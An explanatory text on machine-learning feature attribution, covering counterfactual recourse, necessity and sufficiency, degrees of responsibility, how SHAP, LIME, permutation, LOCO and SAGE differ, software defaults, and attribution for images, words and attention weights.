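The same issue arises when a rejected applicant wants to know what to do next, which researchers call the problem of *recourse*. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The lender's rule adds the salary to five times the balance and requires a total of $225,000, so the applicant is $25,000 short. The nearest counterfactuals raise the salary to $100,000 or the balance to $30,000. But suppose people save 30% of their salary. Each extra dollar of salary then adds 30 cents to the balance and $2.50 to the total, so a salary of $85,000 is enough.

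A counterfactual explanation can also recommend too little. Karimi and colleagues imagine a farming team that follows advice to plant rice at a higher altitude. The new site is also colder, so the predicted yield may not improve. They prove that acting on a counterfactual explanation generally produces the case it describes only if the features we change don't affect any others. They therefore account for these side effects and search for the set of interventions that would change the decision with the least effort. This effort isn't the same as the distance between the two cases, because a feature that changes as a side effect takes no extra effort.

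Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because they considered accurate ones hard to build, hard to explain to the public, and unnecessary for checking a file for errors. If a clerk types the wrong salary, the applicant's bank balance doesn't change. Their simpler method is therefore well suited to contesting a past decision, but someone planning a career change needs a causal model.

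### Necessity and sufficiency

So far we have asked whether a feature was *necessary* for the output, meaning that a change to that feature would have altered the output. We can also ask whether the feature was *sufficient*, meaning that the output would have stayed the same whatever the other features had been.

The difference is easiest to see with two features that are each 0 or 1. OR outputs 1 if at least one feature is 1, and AND outputs 1 only if both are. The case to explain is (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0), so changing a feature means setting it to 0.

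- Under OR, setting one feature to 0 leaves the output at 1, so neither feature is necessary. Each is sufficient, because keeping it at 1 guarantees an output of 1.
- Under AND, setting either feature to 0 changes the output, so each is necessary. Neither is sufficient, because the output also depends on the other feature.

Shapley values are the same for OR and AND. Under OR, the first feature added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Under AND, only the second raises it. Averaged over both orders, each feature's contribution is 1/2 in either case. With two features, a feature's contribution when added first measures sufficiency, its contribution when added second measures necessity, and its Shapley value is the average of the two. A score of 1/2 for each feature therefore doesn't show whether changing one of them would have changed the output.

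For features with many values, we also have to say which changes count. Lowering our applicant's income enough would have changed the loan decision, but raising it would not. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, use a strict definition, in which a set of features is necessary only if every way of changing all of them changes the decision. They prove that some decisions have no necessary set. In their example, a classifier chooses an outing from the weather and a friend's favourite activity, and it picks the cinema on a freezing day for a friend who likes reading. It would still pick the cinema if the friend liked climbing, if the day were mild, or if the day were mild and the friend liked skiing. So each feature, and the pair together, can change without affecting the decision. They also prove that we can't always find new feature values that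 guarantee a different decision whatever values the remaining features take.

Measuring necessity and sufficiency by degree is more practical. Mothilal and colleagues define necessity as the fraction of changes to a feature that flip the output, and sufficiency as the probability that the output stays the same when we keep the feature and vary everything else. If we draw the replacement values from the lender's applicants, a feature's necessity for our applicant's approval equals its influence as Datta and colleagues define it, which is about 0.75 for income and 0 for education. Income's sufficiency is 1, and education's is about 0.25, the approval rate for random incomes.

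For a numerical output, "necessary" can mean that removing a feature changes the output at all, or that removing it leaves nothing to distinguish the output from the baseline. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) uses the second meaning. With v(S) for the average output when only the features in S are known, a set S is

$$\text{sufficient if } |f(x) - v(S)| \le \epsilon, \qquad \text{necessary if } |v(\bar S) - v(\emptyset)| \le \epsilon$$

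where S̄ contains all the other features and ε is a small tolerance. For OR and AND, this gives the same results as before. But for x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), removing x₁ lowers the output from 2 to 1, which is still above the baseline of 0. By this definition x₁ isn't necessary, even though the output depends on it. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* recommends looking for small sets that are both sufficient and necessary. Under both OR and AND, the only such set is the pair.

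Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, also score sets of features, because a ranking of single features doesn't show which combination was enough to produce the output. Their score is 1 if fixing the set guarantees the observed output y, and 0 if fixing it leaves the probability of y unchanged:

$$\mathcal{E}(S) = 1 - \frac{\log P(Y = y \mid do(X_S = x_S))}{\log P(Y = y)}$$

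Here, Y can be the model's output. If the model is again AND, but x₁ is 1 in only 10% of cases and x₂ is 1 in 80%, then at (1, 1) x₁ scores 0.9, x₂ scores 0.1 and the pair scores 1. The rarer condition counts as the better explanation because x₁ = 1 raises the probability that the output is 1 from 8% to 80%. The two features are equally necessary, though, so the score measures only sufficiency.

### Degrees of responsibility

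Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, built a score on necessity. They start from a problem with simple counterfactuals. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made a difference, but it would be odd to say that none of the voters caused the victory. They therefore ask how many other things would have to change before this one became decisive. If the smallest such number is k, the degree of responsibility is

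$$\frac{1}{k + 1}$$

In an 11–0 win, five other voters would have to switch sides before one vote could decide the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six majority voters has a responsibility of 1. Anything that isn't a cause has a responsibility of 0. Chockler (2016) writes in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure broadly matches how people assign responsibility.

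Responsibility separates the two cases that Shapley values treat alike:

| For each feature at (1, 1) | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary? | no | yes |
| Sufficient? | yes | no |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |

Under OR, a feature becomes decisive once the other is set to 0, so k = 1. Under AND, each feature is already decisive, so k = 0 and the two responsibilities add up to 2, even though the output rose by only 1. We therefore can't read responsibility as a share of the credit.

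Responsibility also doesn't measure how large a change is needed to alter the output. Income has a responsibility of 1 for our applicant's approval, and it would still be 1 if the applicant were far above the threshold. We would need the counterfactual distance to tell a narrow approval from a comfortable one.

The score can also depend on how we describe the process. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and either rock would have broken it. If we record only who threw, the outcome is the OR of the two throws, and each has a responsibility of 1/2. But if Suzy's rock arrived first and we add variables for whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's throw is no longer a cause and its responsibility is 0. The responsibility of Suzy's throw is 1, or 1/2 if we exclude situations in which Billy throws alone and misses. By the same reasoning, if a program computes OR by reading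 the first input and stopping if it is 1, the second input has no responsibility when both are 1, even though the program's outputs are the same as those of a program that reads both inputs.

*Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) applied responsibility to classifiers as RESP. In an example from *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (2020), changing one feature value alone flips the label, so that value scores 1. Another value matters only after the first has changed, so it scores 1/2. *Causality-based Explanation* judged RESP's explanations at least as good as SHAP's, but noted that there was no benchmark for explanations. RESP and SHAP measure different things, as the values of 1/2 for OR and 1 for AND illustrate, so a single quality ranking wouldn't mean much.

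### Do attribution rankings track necessity and sufficiency?

People often read the top feature in a SHAP or LIME ranking as the one that decided the outcome. Mothilal and colleagues tested this in 2021 on three datasets about income and credit. For 200 cases from each, they took the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest, then searched for up to eight distinct counterfactuals using DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues.

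The necessity test measured how often the search succeeded when only one feature could change. The sufficiency test measured how far the success rate fell when that feature was fixed and all the others could change, compared with a search that could change every feature.

On the German credit data, no top-three feature had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Searches that changed only the features outside the top three almost always found a counterfactual. Sufficiency was close to 0 on two of the datasets. On the third, from LendingClub, it stayed below 20% with DiCE, even for loan grade, which LIME ranked first in 98% of cases. Mothilal and colleagues concluded that highly ranked features are often neither necessary nor sufficient.

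Parts of this test were very demanding. It compared one feature with 17 others that could all change together. The loan grade has seven levels, so changing it alone can produce at most six distinct counterfactuals, and its measured necessity had to fall when the search was set to find eight. The sufficiency measure is also stricter than the probability it stands for. A feature may preserve the output in 99% of random cases, but its measured sufficiency still falls if the search finds one of the remaining 1%.

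The order of the features is more informative than these absolute levels. Necessity mostly fell with rank, as we would hope, except for LIME's second feature on one dataset. It followed rank less closely for a model with 222 features that predicted hospital admissions. For that model, changing LIME's third feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. In about a quarter of cases, the third feature was the triage nurse's severity rating.

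Later results are also mixed. In *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability*, Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) ranked features for models that predict whether a drilling site contains oil or gas. They changed feature values directly, rather than searching for counterfactuals, and counted how often the prediction changed. In some cases, the LIME or SHAP rankings still didn't match the rankings by necessity or sufficiency. The importance scores in *GradCFA* (2026), which are derived from counterfactuals, put the same feature first as SHAP on all three datasets, but the two methods matched less well on lower-ranked features.

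*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) applied the two measures to language models' explanations of their own decisions. Eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families matched 100 fictional clients to financial advisers and rated the risk of 100 prompts. Each time, they also named the three features that had influenced them most. To measure necessity, Pawar and colleagues changed one feature and checked whether the decision changed. To measure sufficiency, they kept one feature, hid or removed the others, and checked whether the decision stayed the same.

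| | Choosing an adviser | Rating a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Left out a more necessary feature | 58% | 26% |
| Left out a more sufficient feature | 58% | 9% |

The last two rows give the share of responses in which an unnamed feature scored higher than the lowest-scoring named one. With GPT-5.4, that share fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest reasoning setting for advisers, and from 25% to 3% for prompts, so more reasoning helped the model choose sufficient features. The order of the named features didn't improve as steadily. Some of the weak correlation may come from the measurement, since Pawar and colleagues ran each test only three times and many features must have tied.

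Necessity and sufficiency also ranked the named features differently. In the adviser task, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model, so no single ranking could have matched both. Necessity depended on the size of the change. When Pawar and colleagues replaced a risky passage in a prompt with another of the same kind, the first-named risk had an average necessity of 0.31, barely different from the second and third. When they used a contrasting passage instead, its average necessity was 0.71.

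## Which reading each common method adopts

Few attribution methods come with a label such as "effect on the model" or "association", but we can work out the reading from which inputs a method changes, what it leaves alone, what it averages over, and whether it measures the result in the output or in the *loss* (prediction error). Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between methods to choices like these, which users rarely see. They cite a comparison across four tasks in which six methods' explanations of the same output had a median rank correlation below 0.5.

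| Method | What it changes | What it leaves alone | What it averages over | Measures | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (size of the slope) | one input, very slightly | the other inputs | nothing | output | effect on the model, for tiny changes |
| Integrated Gradients | all inputs, moving from a baseline to the case | the model | slopes along the way | output | effect on the model |
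| LIME | several inputs at once | the model | artificial cases, mostly close to the real one | output | effect on the model |
| KernelSHAP | sets of inputs, replaced from a background sample | the known inputs | sets of inputs and background cases | output | effect on the model |
| TreeSHAP, interventional | sets of inputs, replaced from a background sample | the known inputs | sets of inputs and background cases | output, by default | effect on the model |
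| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | sets of inputs, by following both branches of a split | the known inputs | sets of inputs and training cases in each branch | output | a mixture |
| Permutation importance | one column, shuffled | the other columns and the model | the dataset | loss | effect on the model's accuracy |
| Conditional permutation | one column, redrawn to fit the others | the other columns and the model | the dataset | loss | association with the target, given the other features |
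| Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) | one column, deleted before retraining | the training procedure | the dataset | loss | association with the target, given the other features |
| SAGE (Shapley values of the loss), marginal | sets of inputs, replaced from the population | the known inputs | sets of inputs and the dataset | loss | effect on the model's accuracy |
| SAGE, conditional | sets of inputs, replaced from matching cases | the known inputs | sets of inputs and the dataset | loss | association with the target |
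| Impurity importance | nothing | the trained trees | splits made in training | training loss | unclear |
| Partial dependence | one input, set to each value in turn | the other inputs | the whole dataset | output | effect on the model |
| Accumulated local effects (ALE) | one input, in small steps | the other inputs | cases with a similar value of that input | output | effect on the model |

These methods change numbers in a program or dataset, not the people or things those numbers describe, so none of them measures an effect in the world. They also don't find the smallest change that would flip a decision, though a saliency map shows how sensitive one output is to very small changes in the input.

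LIME's scores depend on how much weight it gives to artificial cases far from the real one. Suppose a credit score rises with income up to a ceiling, and an applicant earns slightly more than the ceiling. If LIME gives weight only to very similar incomes, it fits a flat line and gives income an importance score of 0, as a saliency map would. If it also gives weight to much lower incomes, it fits a rising line and gives income a positive score.

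ALE looks like a measure of association because it averages over cases that share a feature's value. Its definition is

$$ALE_j(x_j) = \int_{z_0}^{x_j} E\left[\frac{\partial f(z, X_{-j})}{\partial z} \,\middle|\, X_j = z\right] dz$$

ALE averages the slope of the output with respect to feature j over the cases at each value z of that feature, then adds up these averages from the lowest value z₀ to xⱼ. In the loan model, every slope for education is 0, so education's curve is flat, even though applicants' average score rises by 2.4 for each unit of education. ALE uses the association between features only to choose realistic cases on which to run the model.

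### Shuffling, redrawing and retraining

Permutation importance, conditional permutation and LOCO all measure how much worse predictions become without a feature, but they remove it in different ways. Permutation importance gives each applicant the income of a randomly chosen applicant. Conditional permutation, as *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) defines it, keeps the same model and preserves income's relation to the other features. In effect, each applicant gets the income of someone who matches them on everything else. LOCO deletes the income column, trains a new model and compares the two models' errors.

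SAGE removes sets of features. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), which introduced the method, argues that removing one feature at a time doesn't account for interactions. SAGE has a conditional and a marginal version because, as *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) notes, exact conditional sampling is intractable and people often use marginal sampling instead.

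We can compare all five scores on the loan model. As before, the model's errors in predicting the repayment score have a mean square of 9, and we now assume that they are independent of education as well as income. The table gives the rise in mean squared error that each method assigns to each feature:

| Method | Income | Education |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 18 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation | 6.48 | 0 |
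| LOCO | 3.24 | 0 |
| SAGE, marginal | 9 | 0 |
| SAGE, conditional | 6.12 | 2.88 |

Income has a variance of 0.36 among applicants with the same education, compared with 1 across all applicants, so redrawing it within that group worsens predictions less than shuffling it across everyone. LOCO gives income an even smaller score, because the model retrained without income can estimate it from education. Only conditional SAGE gives education a positive score, because education improves predictions whenever income is missing.

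Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* that conditional permutation gives exactly twice the LOCO score under squared loss, if the original and retrained models both make the best possible predictions. The score doubles because a redrawn feature value adds its own random variation to the error, whereas the retrained model averages over the feature's possible values. They conclude that classifying methods by whether they perturb, marginalise or retrain is misleading, since methods from different classes can estimate the same quantity.

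The statistician Christoph Molnar holds that LOCO describes the learning procedure, while conditional permutation describes only the model at hand. The distinction matters in practice because real models aren't perfect and retraining can change more than one feature's role. But neither method suits an audit of a model with duplicated inputs. If a lender's records contain two identical income columns and the model uses only the first, both methods give that column a score of 0. LOCO retrains the model without the first column, and the new model would use the second instead. Conditional permutation redraws the first column to fit the second, which leaves it unchanged.

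#### What permutation importance measures

Researchers disagree about which association permutation importance reflects when we use it to learn about the target and not only the model. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) links it to a feature's association with the target ignoring the other features, and only under strict assumptions about how the features are related. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that it reflects the association that remains once we know the other features. The best possible model generally doesn't use features that add nothing to the rest, so shuffling them has no effect.

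Two of our examples support Reyero Lobo and colleagues. Education by itself is associated with repayment, but shuffling it doesn't change the predictions. Neither stair-light switch by itself is associated with the light, but shuffling either one ruins the predictions.

A simulation by Ewald and colleagues shows that an argument about the best possible model can fail for a very accurate one. Two of the five features were near-copies of each other and unrelated to the target, but a linear model with interactions, trained on 7,000 cases, included the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. The two parts cancelled in unshuffled data, and the model explained 99.7% of the target's variance on new cases. Shuffling either feature broke the cancellation, so both got positive permutation scores despite having no association of either kind with the target. Conditional permutation and LOCO correctly identified the one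 feature that added information to the rest.

### Defaults that change the reading

People often run these methods with default settings, which can determine the reading. The SHAP package offers two forms of TreeSHAP, its fast method for models built from decision trees. Since version 0.47, the package has used the interventional form if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent form otherwise. Omitting this optional argument therefore changes the value function. The shapiq package defaults to the path-dependent form.

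The path-dependent form fills in missing features with numbers that the tree stored during training. When it reaches a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have both a steady job and savings. Of its past applicants, 40% had both, 40% had neither, 10% had only a job and 10% had only savings. The tree first checks for a job and then, for people with jobs, checks for savings. For an applicant with both, the value functions and Shapley values are:

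| Rule | Nothing known | Job known | Savings known | Both known | Score for job | Score for savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Conditional | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Path-dependent | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

When only the applicant's job status is known, the method estimates savings from people with jobs, 80% of whom have savings, which matches the conditional rule. When only savings are known, it estimates job status from the whole population, 50% of whom have jobs, which matches the marginal rule. Job and savings play the same role in the decision and in the population, but job gets three times the score because the tree checks it first. A tree that checked savings first would make the same decisions with the scores reversed.

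Partial dependence can change in the same way. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.inspection.partial dependence*, the automatic setting uses a fast "recursion" method on models that support it and a slower "brute" method on the rest. Recursion uses the branch weights described above, so the curve for a steady job reaches 0.8 in our example, while the brute method gives 0.5. According to an older manual page, scikit-learn's *Partial dependence plots*, recursion uses the supplied data only to choose which values of the feature to plot, so someone who supplies only the rejected applicants to learn about that group still gets an average based on the training cases.

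The output being explained also depends on software defaults. For a yes-or-no classifier built with the XGBoost package, SHAP explains log-odds by default, whereas for a random forest from scikit-learn it explains probabilities. A contribution of 1 on the log-odds scale raises a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%. Users can also set SHAP to explain the loss for each case, so that the attributions show what made the prediction accurate or inaccurate rather than why the score was high. The default described in CatBoost's *Feature importance* measures how much the prediction changes when a feature changes, except in ranking tasks, where it measures the change in the loss.

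### What a zero score establishes

Raskutti and colleagues distinguish the kind of irrelevance a method *targets* from the kind it *identifies*. A method targets the kind its designers built it to detect. It identifies a kind if every feature that is irrelevant in that sense scores zero and every feature that scores zero is irrelevant in that sense. Many methods guarantee only one of these conditions.

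| Method | Targeted irrelevance | Irrelevant features score 0? | Features that score 0 are irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | no association with the target on its own | yes | yes |
| Correlation | no association with the target on its own | yes | no |
| LOCO | the best predictions are as good without it | yes | yes |
| Saliency map | no effect on the output near this case | yes | no |
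| Integrated Gradients | no effect on the output along the path | yes | no |
| Causal Shapley value | setting it never changes the average output | yes | no |
| SAGE, conditional | the best predictions are as good without it | no | yes |
| Impurity importance | unclear | no | no |

If a method always gives irrelevant features a score of zero, a nonzero score proves that a feature is relevant, but a relevant feature may also score zero. For example, the correlation between x and y = x² is zero when x is symmetric around zero, though mutual information detects the relation because it measures any kind of dependence. Integrated Gradients and causal Shapley values add up positive and negative contributions, which can cancel. Raskutti and colleagues claim only that nothing rules out such cancellation for causal Shapley values, not that it is common.

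If we compute conditional SAGE with the best possible predictions for each set of features, a feature's contributions are never negative, so a score of zero means that the feature never helps, even when we already know all the others. But a positive score may come entirely from situations in which other features are missing.

These guarantees apply to exact scores, and some are weaker than they look. LOCO identifies its target by definition, since relevance here is defined as the drop in accuracy that LOCO measures. The score also depends on the type of model and the loss function. Suppose a feature affects how unpredictable repayment is but not its average. Under squared loss, the best prediction ignores the feature and LOCO gives it 0, even though it is associated with repayment. Partial dependence similarly identifies a flat average curve, but the model may still use a feature whose curve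 is flat. If f = xⱼ·xₖ and xₖ is independent of xⱼ with a mean of zero, the curve for xⱼ is flat because the positive and negative effects average out.

#### Why Shapley averages credit upstream features

SAGE gives redundant features positive scores because it averages over the orders in which features are added. Raskutti and colleagues use the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y, in which each variable equals the one before it plus independent noise. Once we know X₃, X₁ and X₂ add nothing to a prediction of Y.

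Suppose X₁ and each noise term have a variance of 1. Knowing X₁ alone explains 1 unit of Y's variance, knowing X₂ explains 2 and knowing X₃ explains 3. Knowing several of them explains only as much as knowing the latest one in the chain. X₁ therefore adds 1 unit in the third of the orders where it comes first and nothing in the rest, so its Shapley value is 1/3. The same calculation gives 5/6 for X₂ and 11/6 for X₃, for a total of 3. The LOCO scores are 0, 0 and 1.

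The right choice depends on what the scores are for. If a clinic could drop one of three tests, it should use LOCO, which shows that it can drop either of the first two. A clinic that often has incomplete results has a reason to value those two tests.

Raskutti and colleagues also describe MinShap, which replaces the average with the smallest contribution over all sets of other features. X₁ then scores 0, as it does under LOCO. But MinShap also gives both stair-light switches 0, because each adds nothing when the other is unknown. MinShap identifies irrelevant features only if a feature that adds nothing to one set of features also adds nothing to every larger set.

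#### Why impurity importance has no clear target

A decision tree splits its training cases repeatedly, each time choosing the feature and cut-off that most reduce *impurity*, a measure of how mixed the outcomes in each group are. A feature's impurity importance is the total reduction from all the splits on it. This score describes how the tree was trained, and the same data can produce different scores for the same feature.

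If two columns are identical and either predicts the target perfectly, a tree can split on either, so the software has to break the tie. In a random forest, which combines many partly randomised trees, both columns can receive credit even though each is redundant given the other. For the stair light, the first split doesn't reduce impurity, because the light is on half the time whichever way that switch points. The second split separates the cases perfectly, so whichever switch happens to be used there gets all the credit.

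Impurity importance also favours features with many values, because they offer more places to split. In scikit-learn's example *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, a column of random numbers ranked among the most important features. The forest had fitted its training data perfectly but was right on only 81% of new cases. Impurity importance is calculated from the training data alone, so it includes splits that fit only individual cases.

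Tree packages offer other importance scores too. XGBoost reports *gain* (a feature's share of the total improvement from splits), *cover* (which reflects how many cases its splits affect) and *frequency* (how often the trees use it). A positive score on any of them shows that the trees split on the feature, but little more.

### A simulation with ten mechanisms

Raskutti and colleagues tested these distinctions on ten artificial mechanisms, each with 18 features. Twelve were random numbers with no role, and the other six were related to one another or to the target in a way that differed between mechanisms. For each mechanism, they generated seven datasets at each of three sample sizes (50, 500 and 5,000). They then calculated the share of total importance that each method gave to irrelevant features, under each definition of irrelevance. The same scores could therefore look good under one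 definition and bad under another.

In one mechanism, three features determined the average outcome, and each had a noisy copy that the true formula did not use. Correlation gave the copies high scores because they were associated with the outcome. The lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, gave the copies scores of zero. So did knockoffs, which compare each feature with an artificial one that has the same relations to the other features but no separate link to the outcome. Knockoffs separated originals from copies better in larger samples. MinShap gave even the originals scores of zero, because each added only a little once its copy was known, and taking the smallest of many noisy estimates reduced that small amount to zero.

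Another mechanism had two chains of three features, and only the last feature in each chain entered the formula. SAGE and correlation gave the earlier features nonzero scores, and SAGE did worst of all the methods when those features counted as irrelevant to prediction. But changing an earlier feature in the world would change the outcome through the later ones, so SAGE's nonzero scores were correct under the causal definition, even though SAGE had used no causal information.

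The third disagreement arose when the outcome depended on the square of a feature u and the dataset also contained a noisy copy of u². The copy adds nothing to a prediction that already uses u correctly. But a linear model can't use u, because u and u² are uncorrelated when u is uniformly distributed from −1 to 1. The lasso therefore credited the copy. Permutation importance, Integrated Gradients and the variance of the partial dependence curve credited u, because Raskutti and colleagues applied them to the true formula. For this mechanism, they also restricted the risk-based methods to linear models, so the best achievable predictions depended on the copy. Whether the copy is important depends on whether importance means adding information or being useful to a linear model.

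The simulation is better evidence about what the methods target than about how well they would work in practice, because using the true formula removed the errors that a trained model would introduce. Those errors can be large. LOCO, which did require training, can detect interactions in principle, but it failed to do so in the two mechanisms built from them because the trained models hadn't learned the interactions accurately.

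The methods also disagreed on real data. Raskutti and colleagues trained a random forest on 300 molecular measurements from 461 tumours to tell two types of cancer apart. Integrated Gradients gave a high score to the protein beta-catenin, because the predicted probability changed sharply with its level. Knockoffs gave no evidence that beta-catenin added information beyond the other measurements. For one microRNA, the lasso and knockoffs gave high scores even though its partial dependence curve was nearly flat. A biologist choosing what to study next would pick different molecules depending on the method.

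### Removing image patches and words

An income can be replaced by another income, but it is less obvious what should replace part of a picture or a sentence. The replacement determines what the score means. For a patch of an image, there are at least four options:

- *Black it out.* The score compares the patch with a black square. If black regions are themselves informative, as in an X-ray, the square adds evidence of its own.
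- *Blur it.* The colour and overall brightness remain, so the score measures only the effect of fine detail.
- *Paste in a patch from another image.* This is the marginal approach, and it can create edges and combinations that no camera would record.
- *Fill it in from the surroundings with a generative model.* This is close to the conditional approach. If the surroundings already show that the patch contains a wheel, the model will draw another wheel and the patch will score almost nothing, even if the classifier relies on it.

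The choice of baseline can also prevent some inputs from getting any credit. Raskutti and colleagues compared explanations of how a digit-recognition network classified ten handwritten zeros. One method, gradient × input, multiplies the slope of the network's output with respect to each pixel by that pixel's difference from a black baseline. A pixel in the black hole of the zero doesn't differ from the baseline, so it scores 0, even though filling the hole with white might change the predicted digit. With a white baseline, the fully white parts of the stroke would score 0 instead, and the hole could get credit.

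The same test shows how a saliency map can be blank even when some pixels mattered. For the digits that the network recognised most confidently, the output had levelled off, so the slopes were nearly zero. Integrated Gradients still produced a clear pattern because it also used slopes from partly darkened versions of the digit. SHAP's maps were more diffuse, perhaps partly because limited computing time meant the test sampled only 7,300 sets of pixels, a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

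#### Words

Suppose a model rates the sentiment of "The film was not good, so I asked for a refund", and we want a score for "not". Deleting it gives "The film was good, so I asked for a refund", which is grammatical but means something else. Replacing it with "never" barely changes the meaning, so "not" would seem unimportant. Replacing it with "very" removes the negation but adds emphasis, so the score reflects both changes. Sarpong and Commey mention a paraphrase of the sentence as a possible reference, which would test the choice of words while keeping the meaning.

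We could also cover the word with a mask marker, a symbol that stands for a missing word. Some language models learn to fill in such markers during training, so they may infer the negation from "refund". The marker is meaningless to a model that has never seen it. If another language model fills the gap, it will often supply a negation again. The score then measures what "not" adds to the rest of the sentence, and it may be low even though the sentiment model depends heavily on negation.

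The choice of replacement passage can change results substantially. In the test by Pawar and colleagues, the first-named risk looked far more necessary when a contrasting passage replaced it than when a similar one did. Using a similar passage tests whether the decision depended on that particular risk, while using a contrasting one tests whether it depended on any such risk being present.

For language models that generate text, we also have to choose which output to explain. In "The capital of France is", the word "capital" may make every city name more likely, while "France" favours Paris over Rome. If we explain the probability of "Paris", both words can score highly. If we explain the difference between the log-probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome", "France" keeps its score, but "capital" may lose most of its score.

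#### Attention weights

Most language models contain *attention heads*, components that combine information from different positions in a text. For each position, a head takes a weighted average of vectors (lists of numbers) computed from the positions available to it. The weights in this average, called attention weights, are never negative and sum to 1, so they look like shares of importance.

A model with a single head is enough to show why they aren't. Let aᵢ be the attention weight on word i, and let uᵢ be what that word's vector would contribute to the output if it had all the weight. The output is

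$$f = \sum_i a_i u_i$$

If we delete word i and the head rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, the output falls by

$$\frac{a_i\,(u_i - f)}{1 - a_i}$$

The effect depends on how far the word's contribution lies from the average as well as on its weight. Here are the results for three words, with an output of 1:

| Word | Attention weight | Contribution uᵢ | Fall in output if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
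| first | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| second | 0.3 | 3 | 0.86 |
| third | 0.1 | −5 | −0.67 |

The first word gets most of the attention, but deleting it doesn't change the output because the other two words average to the same value. The third word gets the least attention, and deleting it raises the output by two-thirds.

Attention weights show which positions a head takes information from. If a position has a weight of zero, the head takes nothing directly from it. But real models have many heads in many layers, and after the first layer the vector at each position already contains information from other words. In a later layer, a head with a large weight on the position of "refund" may be taking in information about "not". To find out whether a word affects the output, we have to change the word and run the model again. Changing an attention weight measures the effect of one step inside the model,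 which may involve several words.

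## Correlated features: whether an unused feature can deserve credit

Education has a weight of zero in the lender's model. For our applicant, its marginal Shapley value is 0 and its conditional one is 1.2. Some researchers consider the 1.2 a mistake, because a feature that the model doesn't use should score zero. Others reply that computing marginal values involves running the model on combinations of features that never occur, where its outputs are not very informative.

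### The dummy axiom

Sundararajan and Najmi turned the first position into an axiom called Dummy. As Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, state it, feature j must score zero if

$$f(x_j, x_{-j}) = f(x'_j, x_{-j}) \quad \text{for all } x_j,\ x'_j \text{ and } x_{-j}$$

Conditional Shapley values violate this axiom but satisfy Shapley's own condition, which applies to the value function v, not the model f. The axiom therefore needs a separate argument. One argument is that many features the model doesn't use are correlated with income. If education can receive credit because of such a correlation, so can an applicant's shoe size or choice of newspaper, even if the lender never asked about them.

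Both value functions give 3 when income is known, and both still give 3 when we add education. Raskutti and colleagues prove a general version of this. If f determines the outcome exactly and is smooth enough, and the other features never fix the value of feature j, then f ignores j exactly when j adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. Education's 1.2 comes entirely from the order in which we learn education before income. The dispute is therefore about whether a feature deserves credit for standing in for another that we have chosen to hide.

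### Cases that never occur

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling the pregnancy column to measure its importance means running the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

The loan data have a milder form of the same problem. Among real applicants with an education of 1, incomes average 0.8, and only about one in 370 is more than 1.8 away from that average. If we draw incomes from the whole population instead, about one in six is that far away. These unusual combinations are harmless for the formula 3·x1, because we know its output for every input. But a trained model has learned only from real cases, so its outputs elsewhere depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

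In 2019, Hooker and Mentch tested how correlation between features affects permutation importance. They simulated a target that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Permutation importance should have ranked all five equally. For random forests and neural networks trained on 2,000 cases, it ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. It gave the correct order for linear models. They prove that in a linear model, permutation importance depends only on a feature's weight and variance, so correlations don't affect it.

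In a second simulation, a forest was trained on a target that depended only on x1, while x2 was strongly correlated with x1. Each decision tree splits the feature space into regions, called leaves, and predicts the average target of the training cases in each leaf. No training case combines a large x1 with a small x2, so the leaf that covers this combination must also include cases from elsewhere. In some trees, these are cases where both features are large, and in others, cases where both are small. The forest's average prediction for this combination therefore depends on x2, although its predictions for real cases barely do. Shuffling x2 creates many such unusual combinations, so x2 appears important even though the target doesn't depend on it.

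Taken literally, that score is correct, because the forest does respond to x2 in the corners. But this response is only a by-product of how trees extrapolate to regions without data, and it will never affect an applicant.

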